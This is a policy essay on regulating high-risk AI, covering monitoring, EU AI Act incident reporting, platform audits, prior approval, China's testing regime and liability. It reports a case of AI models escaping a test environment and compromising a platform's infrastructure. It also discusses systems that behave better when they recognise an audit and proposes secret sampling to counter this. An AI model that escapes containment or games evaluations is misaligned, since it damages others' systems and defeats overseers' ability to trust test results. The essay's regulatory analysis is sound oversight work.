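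The reviewers' mistakes can distort the error count. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, they add about ten false errors a month, and an error rate that is still 2% appears to have risen to 3%. The provider should therefore measure the original 2% with the same reviewers and procedure.

Monitoring detects a large rise in the failure rate much sooner than a small one. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated a monitor that checks every case as it arrives. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the alarm sounded after 55 cases on average. When it rose from 2% to 8%, the alarm sounded within 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs, and in those runs it took 490 cases on average. The simulation assumed that somebody learns immediately whether each case failed, which is true of very few of the systems discussed here.

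### From an alarm to a withdrawal

A provider may have to act on an alarm even without proof that the system breaks the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" a system non-compliant must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and inform deployers. If the provider promised an error rate of 2% in the technical file and the sample contains 34 errors, it arguably has such a reason once it has ruled out mistakes by its reviewers. If the system also endangers health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The correction may itself require a new assessment.

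Deployers often notice problems first. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think following the instructions creates a risk, they must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. A benefits office that cannot easily return to deciding claims by hand will hesitate to stop, so the plan should include a manual procedure that staff have practised.

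### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents*. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines:

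| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a *widespread infringement* that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has already established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It is less clear when the reporting period starts. The article counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so a hospital that takes twelve days to inform the provider might leave it only three days to report. Providers should require deployers to notify them promptly under their contracts.

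Providers report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the Office instead. Makers of medical devices report deaths and injuries under medical device law, and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission must add the monitoring and reporting duties to the machinery law.

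After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples of such changes. A fraud filter that updates itself every night could destroy the evidence, so its provider needs to save a copy of each version.

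The Commission was supposed to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. It released the draft on 26 September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed the final version among the texts planned for 2026. The draft interprets causation broadly. If a program misreads a scan and the doctor relies on the result, the harm to the patient counts, but harm from a use that nobody could have expected does not. The draft also treats performance below the level stated in the technical file as a malfunction. A monitoring alarm can therefore be the first sign of a reportable incident, although the provider has to report it only if one of the listed harms follows.

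The duty to report incidents under Article 73 starts on 2 August 2026, but it will probably have no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August did not change, and the 2026 amendments did not give Article 73 a later one. But the amendments did postpone the classification rules, and until those apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. Some countries may need the extra time. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to set up the authorities that will receive the reports.

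Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already report incidents to the AI Office under a separate rule. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI did so after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why bias seldom becomes an incident

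Bias is harder to notice than a crash or a death because it is a difference between rates, which no single decision reveals. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of equally suitable women. A woman it rejects knows only that she was rejected, and the tool rejects most men too. An employer with 50 applicants of each sex sees 15 recommended men and 12 recommended women, which could easily be chance. The gap would become statistically significant only with about 420 applicants of each sex. The provider could combine data from many employers, but only if they record who applied and share the results.

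The draft guidance would narrow the duty further, to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission wants to spare authorities many reports that need no action, which is reasonable for a single disputed loan. But a provider has to find a pattern before it can know that the scale is large, and Article 73 does not require it to look for one, so that task falls to the monitoring plan.

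Providers also have reasons not to conclude that a hiring tool has unlawfully discriminated. An unequal outcome is unlawful only if the employer cannot justify it, and courts often take years to settle that question. A provider that reports a breach takes a position on it and gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Reports under Article 73 could therefore be as rare as complaints about hiring tools have been in New York.

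A provider that finds such a pattern, perhaps after two years, may have only two days to report it, because a tool that disadvantages women in three member states at once could be a widespread infringement.

The final guidance could help by setting a statistical trigger for reporting. For instance, a provider would have to report when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's and the difference is statistically significant. Reporting would not be an admission that the difference is unlawful. The authority already has to pass reports about fundamental rights to the public bodies that enforce those rights, and those bodies are better placed to judge whether an employer can justify the difference.

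### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best evidence on what monitoring finds comes from the United States, where the FDA publishes recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for devices in general that used the same main authorisation route. That route usually requires a maker to show that its device is similar to one already on sale, and often involves no clinical trial.

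Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no study of how the device performs on patients. This fits the view that testing on patients finds faults that otherwise surface after release. But the study did not assign validation at random, so other differences between the devices may explain part of the link. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and so have more users who might notice a fault.

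The early timing is also less striking than it looks, because many of the devices were new. One that the FDA authorised in early 2024 could not have had a recall in its third year by the time the study ended. Recalls also do not measure harm. In the United States the term includes a software update that corrects a fault, and a company that monitors carefully may recall more often than one that never checks. A device that gradually starts to miss more tumours may never appear in recall records. Still, the findings are a good reason to watch a new device most closely in its first year and to ask for clinical evidence beforehand.

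### Giving a conformity claim an expiry date

A declaration of conformity describes a system as it was on the day of signing. deVadoss would replace it with a claim about the system's failure rate. For instance, a provider might claim with 97.5% confidence that its system fails in less than 5% of cases for a declared mix of uses. The claim would cover a fixed number of future cases. It would lapse after those cases, or earlier if a monitoring alarm went off or the system changed in any way, and a fallback such as human staff would then take over.

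The proposal also includes an *error budget*. Every audit has a small chance of passing a bad system, so a provider that keeps coming back will eventually pass one by luck. The budget limits that chance across all its audits. deVadoss simulated three versions over 24 audits of 400 cases each, where good systems failed 2% of the time and bad ones were exactly at the 5% limit:

| Rule | Good systems that passed | Runs in which at least one bad system passed |
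|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted chance of error at each audit | 21% | 1% |
| Use the same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Earn back some budget with each pass | 92% | 34% |

The first rule would drive good products off the market. The third rule looks worst in the last column, but it controls a different quantity, roughly the share of passes that go to bad systems, and that share stayed below 3%. A regulator that cares about the market as a whole might accept that, though someone who depends on one particular system might not.

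The proposal also addresses systems that behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of real cases in advance and examines them afterwards, so the system cannot tell which ones count. Suppose a system fails in 6% of real cases, but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it passes an ordinary audit 74% of the time, but passes an audit using the secret sample 0.2% of the time. Someone independent has to judge the sampled cases, because a provider that judges its own failures could undo the benefit.

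These guarantees would require large samples to cover small groups. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the system fails on 15% of them, the system still passes an overall audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that a separate guarantee for the group requires 312 of its cases, which means drawing 31,200 cases at random. Sampling the group directly would take far fewer cases, but it raises the same privacy problems as bias testing.

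Fallbacks also cost money. If a system's failure rate has risen to 20% and human staff fail on 1% of cases, switching to staff prevents 19 failures per 100 cases. The switch is worthwhile only if the harm from those 19 failures exceeds the extra cost of having staff handle the 100 cases. An authority that counts only incidents will always favour the switch, even if claimants then wait months for a decision.

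All the evidence for the scheme comes from simulation, and parts of the scheme are too strict. If any change ends the claim, a security patch requires a new audit, whereas the AI Act lets providers plan for routine updates. deVadoss also overstates the contrast when writing that the Act's duties after release have no expiry. Certificates from notified bodies last four or five years, though the criticism is accurate for systems that providers assess themselves, because those declarations never expire.

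Those systems are the best place to start. Legislators could require the provider to renew its declaration each year with results from monitoring. The benefit system's provider already checks 12,000 claims a year. If it finds 240 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.75% to 2.25%. That is good evidence for renewal, and the provider wouldn't need to check any more claims to get it. The main additional cost would be paying an outsider to confirm that the sample was random and the labels were right.

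### Does monitoring make the public test subjects?

Critics can object that monitoring turns members of the public into test subjects. The AI Act partly supports this objection, because people can usually refuse to take part in a real-world test before release. Someone who claims a benefit after the provider has signed its declaration has no such choice, even though this may be only a week later. The 2,000 families in the example above would be harmed by a fault that a longer test might have found before release.

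A provider cannot make up for missing tests by promising to monitor a system closely after release. Monitoring is still worthwhile, because every new product has undiscovered faults and without monitoring people would suffer the same harm for longer. But the fact that faults are inevitable is a poor argument for releasing a system early.

The objection is strongest when people cannot avoid the system, as with public benefits, and when they belong to a group too small for the tests to have covered. In those cases the provider should tell people that it is still measuring the error rate, start with few users, check more cases in the first months and correct past decisions when it finds a fault. Correcting past decisions matters most to the people affected, but Article 72 does not require it. A provider can repair its system for future claimants without telling the families it wrongly refused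 that there was an error.

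## Choosing among the legal instruments

Conformity assessment is one of several instruments a legislator can use to control risky AI. They differ in who evaluates the system, when, on what evidence, and whether the evaluator can keep it off the market.

| Instrument | Who judges | When | On what evidence | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The provider | Before release | Its own tests and documents | None, though an authority can withdraw the system later |
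| Third-party certification | An independent body that the provider pays | Before release, with periodic audits afterwards | The provider's documents and the body's own tests | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Prior approval or licence | A public authority | Before release | Whatever the authority demands | Yes |
| Deployer impact assessment | The organisation that will use the system | Before first use | Its knowledge of the setting and the people affected | None, but it can decide not to use the system |
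| Recurring audit | An outside auditor, usually one the company picks | Every year during use | Records, interviews and some tests | None, but an authority can act on the findings |
| Filing with mandatory testing | The provider tests and an authority reviews | Before public launch | Results on question sets with fixed pass marks | Yes, by refusing the filing |
| Liability | A court | After harm | What the victim can show and the company must disclose | Little beyond the threat of damages |

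In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when to rely on lawsuits and when to rely on safety rules. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and they cost little to administer until harm occurs. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the damage it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue. A hiring tool gives legislators reasons to use both, because its provider knows far more about it than any official does, but the people it wrongly rejects hardly ever sue. Legislators therefore usually need more than one instrument.

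Whether or not providers should be allowed to assess themselves, self-declaration and certification both measure a system against a purpose that the provider wrote, often before anyone knows which council or clinic will use it. Someone else has to assess whether the system suits the people there.

### Impact assessments by deployers

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how an AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies to systems with a listed use, other than in critical infrastructure. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what could harm those people, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then send the results to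 the market surveillance authority. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must do this assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool does not have to. This distinction makes sense for welfare or policing, where people cannot go elsewhere. It is harder to defend for hiring, because a wrongful rejection hurts an applicant as much whether the employer is public or private.

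The authority receives the results but does not approve them, so a council can describe a serious risk, propose a weak remedy and deploy the system anyway. In 2026 the European Union let deployers refer to assessments they have already done under data protection law, and told the AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool. Reusing earlier work is sensible, but the automated tool is riskier. If it suggests answers, councils with very different residents may submit nearly identical assessments.

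Canadian federal departments must complete and publish a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people, and the score determines which safeguards they must apply. If the score is high enough, a person must make the final decision. Legislators who adopt impact assessments should also tie safeguards to the results, because otherwise a deployer can disclose a risk without having to reduce it.

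### What platform audits have shown

The best evidence on recurring audits comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the *systemic risks* they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Under Article 37, they must also pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year.

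On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its search function, which has 159.1 million users, must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A recital of the European Union's 2026 regulation also makes these assessments and audits the starting point for assessing any AI built into such a service.

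Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, citing KPMG (2026), reports that negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Yet 19 of the 21 platforms that had published second-round reports still received a negative overall opinion, because failing one obligation is enough to receive one. For example, a platform with 40 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would fail at least one about 92% of the time.

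The fall to 6% is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. In both years the shares of positive, partly positive and negative opinions add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. KPMG is also one of the auditors.

Auditors often withhold opinions where they matter most. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. These firms belong to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored this advice and gave negative opinions on how X managed systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. If the statistics leave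 out withheld opinions, X's change of auditor alone removed negative findings from them.

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. This is a good reason to limit an opinion to the available evidence, but not to withhold the opinion. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

Auditors often accept weak evidence as well. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-round audits. YouTube's auditors wrote that it distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures or method. Meta's auditors relied on the ages users had stated. TikTok's auditors said they could not tell whether its recommendation settings had worked throughout the period, because they lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. TikTok received negative conclusions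 where its auditors admitted such limits, while vaguer claims about other platforms passed, which rewards auditors for claiming more than they know.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for failing to set audit criteria and for being reluctant to test recommender systems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined reports on 19 services and found serious problems in how auditors verified transparency.

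Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated accounts, such as accounts for 14-year-olds, and record which advertisements the platform shows them. This tests what the system does rather than whether a policy exists. The results can depend on how long the simulated child browses and what it clicks on, so auditors would have to publish those choices.

The platforms' risk assessments have similar faults. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not how many AI-generated videos it missed. X is under investigation over sexual images made with its own chatbot, Grok, yet in its assessment it treats such images mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere.

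Even a strict auditor cannot force a platform to change. FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, yet Pornhub still refuses to verify every user's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only after its own investigation.

A legislator copying this model should let the regulator choose the auditor and have platforms pay into a common fund. Mandatory rotation of auditors is not enough if the platform picks the replacement, as X did. The AI Office can already appoint independent auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. The EU could extend that idea to platforms, since the European Commission has asked for evidence for its evaluation of the Digital Services Act (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services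 Act*).

### Prior approval, delay and capture

Under prior approval, a company must convince a public authority before it can sell its product. This approach has been used longest for medicines. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the FDA, found the safety data on the sedative thalidomide inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but it never went on general sale in the United States. Kelsey had not foreseen the birth defects. An authority that insists on good evidence can therefore stop some harms nobody has predicted, which partly answers the objection that assessors lack foresight.

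The same caution can keep good products from people who need them. The FDA approved propranolol for high blood pressure several years after British regulators did. Congress responded to such delays in 1992 by letting drug companies pay fees in return for review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers miss problems when they hurry.

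The other danger is capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it regulates. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed. It had the legal power to refuse approval, but knew too little about the design independently of Boeing. An authority for AI would face the same problem if only the leading developers could afford the experts.

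A simple calculation shows when approval is worth the delay. Suppose good medical tools save lives and bad ones cost lives. Let *q* be the share of tools that are bad, *c* the share of those that the authority would catch, *H* the lives a bad tool costs before someone withdraws it, and *D* the lives lost while a good tool waits. Prior approval saves lives on balance if

> *qcH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If approval takes five months and a good tool saves ten lives a month, the delay leads to 50 deaths that the tool would have prevented. If a bad tool would cause 1,000 deaths and the authority catches 80% of bad tools, requiring approval saves lives overall when more than about 6% of tools are bad. If monitoring would remove a bad tool after 100 deaths, that threshold rises to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why prior approval suits harms that are irreversible or slow to come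 to light, and why better monitoring weakens the case for it.

Approval also depends on what the authority demands, as the recalls of AI medical devices without reported clinical validation suggest.

### Filing with mandatory tests in China

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. Officials can reject a filing, so the procedure works much like licensing.

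Unlike the AI Act, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. A 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. It must answer nearly all of another set of harmless questions, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

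With these figures, the test is repeatable and a small company knows what it has to achieve, but they suit only common failures. A model that answers 25 of 500 forbidden questions passes, even though its true failure rate could be about 7%. For instructions on making a weapon, even one failure in a thousand may be too many.

The listed risks include political content that the government wants to suppress. This illustrates a danger of requiring approval before public release, because the approving authority also gains power over what the model may output. A democratic legislator could adopt the pass marks but should limit them to defined physical and legal harms, and let developers challenge a refusal in court.

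### Liability when nobody can trace the cause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

Opacity makes a defect and its causal link to the harm hard to prove, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. A technical file drawn up for a conformity assessment can therefore help a victim years later.

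The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, so someone hurt by a warehouse robot can use it. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, which excludes a rejected job applicant. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. Where the defence is available, it could weaken the directive for the most unpredictable systems.

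The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more people. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but an applicant who never learns how others scored has few such facts.

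Liability gives a company little incentive to fix a fault when victims are unlikely to win in court. Suppose a faulty hiring tool costs each wrongly rejected applicant €10,000, and 1 in 200 of them wins that sum in court. The company can expect to pay €50 per victim. If a repair costs €500 per victim, society would gain from it but the company would lose money. Insurance and fines can narrow the gap between the harm and what the company pays, but only if someone finds the fault.

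### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test against, so the AI Act leaves it outside conformity assessment and gives its developer separate duties. Other governments have also chosen disclosure and testing over certification. In late 2026 the main arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | What developers of the most capable models do | Outside testing | Power to stop release |
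|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | No duty to arrange it | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No duty to arrange it | None |
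| UK and US government institutes | Give testers access by agreement | Yes, if the developer agrees | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None |

The EU's arrangement is the strictest. Its Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding. Developers that sign can use the Code to show compliance. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that they do not get a presumption of conformity, so following the Code protects them less than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

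The Code requires developers to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, 2026). This makes it harder for a company to claim after an accident that nobody was responsible for a warning, but it does not give any of those people a threshold at which to stop a release.

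Government institutes have expertise that most authorities lack. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. But developers grant the access, so they can limit how much time testers get, which version they test and what internal information they see. An institute that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to future models.

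The Paris Call (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits the signatories as a group to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but it calls on developers to support this only where appropriate and in line with existing practices. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

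Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Japan and the United Kingdom but not the company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Later signings would explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

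In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body for advanced models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse.

Mandatory testing is a better next step than licensing, which requires the authority to decide that a model is safe enough for every use. Nobody can yet show that. For a testing duty, it is enough that independent experts get proper access for a fixed period, and the duty would also end the institutes' dependence on invitations. The legislator could add a narrow power to delay release when the experts find a listed danger, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the developer has no adequate safeguard.

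### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

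Colorado's new law still requires companies to inform people and keep records, but it drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that companies are now liable for their own share of the fault, and developers only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. This is fairer to a developer whose customer misuses a tool, but a wrongly rejected job applicant now has to work out whether the model or the employer's settings caused the rejection, and may not be able to tell.

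Enforcement may start later than January. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that the attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027, and that the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against the earlier law. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement of both the earlier law and the new one until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the rules are final.

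South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. They need only make an effort to assess the impact on people's rights, and the law does not require an authority's approval before release. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. A large company could treat such a fine as a minor expense, so the law's effect will depend more on the government's power to order corrections.

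### The case for prior approval

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer justifies it. The developer chose to build the system and has the information about it, and the people at risk did not agree to bear that risk. An authority is in its strongest position before the first sale, because once a system has thousands of customers, withdrawing it disrupts their work and the provider has money to fight the withdrawal. An authority that reviews every applicant can also notice, for example, that five hiring tools rely on the same flawed test.

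Opponents reply that an authority without clear criteria will either approve almost everything or refuse arbitrarily. This is a serious problem for general assistants, but much less so for a car that parks itself, for which regulators have already written specific tests. Opponents also say that licences may protect the market leaders, because large companies can afford a long procedure and small ones cannot. Fees that rise with a company's size would help, but they would not make up for months without sales. If the software changes every few weeks, an approval soon becomes outdated unless the authority also approves limits for future changes.

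These replies count against licensing AI in general. The argument for licensing still largely holds for a narrow class of systems that can cause irreversible harm before anyone intervenes and for which testers can write meaningful criteria.

### The case for lighter duties

Supporters of lighter duties argue that legislators know too little about how AI will develop to write detailed rules early. Such rules will end up covering outdated systems, and the delays to the AI Act's standards show how hard it is to prepare even the rules legislators have chosen. Strict duties also keep useful systems from patients and small firms, a loss that accident statistics don't measure. Courts can already punish discrimination and negligence whether or not a company used AI. On this view, legislators should require companies to be open about what they do, and add duties once real harms show where they are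 needed.

The argument is persuasive for uses with small or reversible harms. But existing law works only if someone can find out what happened, and without mandatory records, evidence of real harms may never appear. New York City's hiring law required little more than publication, and the public still cannot tell which employers comply. Late standards justify postponing a duty that depends on them, as the EU did, but not abandoning checks.

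A light regime should therefore keep the duties that produce evidence: registration, logs, notice to the people affected, and an authority's right to test the system without warning. These cost far less than a certificate and let legislators see whether the lighter approach is failing.

### Matching the instrument to the difficulty

The most useful instruments for addressing **opacity** give someone outside the company a right to information. Certification does this before release, and court-ordered disclosure does it after harm. An annual audit helps only if the auditor tests the system, because reviewing policies doesn't make the system less opaque. A licence adds little unless the authority has its own technical staff.

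Addressing **bias** requires at least two instruments, because part of it comes from the system and part from where people use it. The provider can compare error rates across groups before release, and a certifier can check its figures. Only the deployer knows who applies and what cut-off it uses, so it should assess the impact before deployment and have an independent auditor test the results each year. Liability is a weak substitute for either set of checks, since few victims can see the pattern across cases.

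The choice of instrument for **unpredictability** depends on its source. Certification or filing with fixed pass marks works well for random outputs, because testers can measure how often the outputs are wrong. For unfamiliar inputs and systems that keep learning, the legislator has to rely more on monitoring and recurring audits. Strict liability also helps in these cases, because a company that must pay for injuries it did not foresee has a reason to keep looking for faults, unless the law excuses it for faults nobody knew about.

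For **autonomous** systems, the timing of the assessment matters most. If a system can injure someone before a person can react, an authority should approve it and its operating limits beforehand, as regulators do for driverless vehicles. A software agent that books meetings does not need a licence, but if an agent can cut off a patient's medication or a family's benefits, an outside party should at least test its permissions and stop button, and the organisation that gives it those powers should carry out an impact assessment.

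A system that a welfare office uses to stop payments automatically may be complex, biased, unpredictable and partly autonomous. A sensible combination would be certification before release, an impact assessment by the office, a yearly audit by a firm that the authority chooses, and a right to compensation for families whose payments the system wrongly stops. The same test results and logs should serve all four instruments, since an office that has to write four separate reports will have less time to read them.
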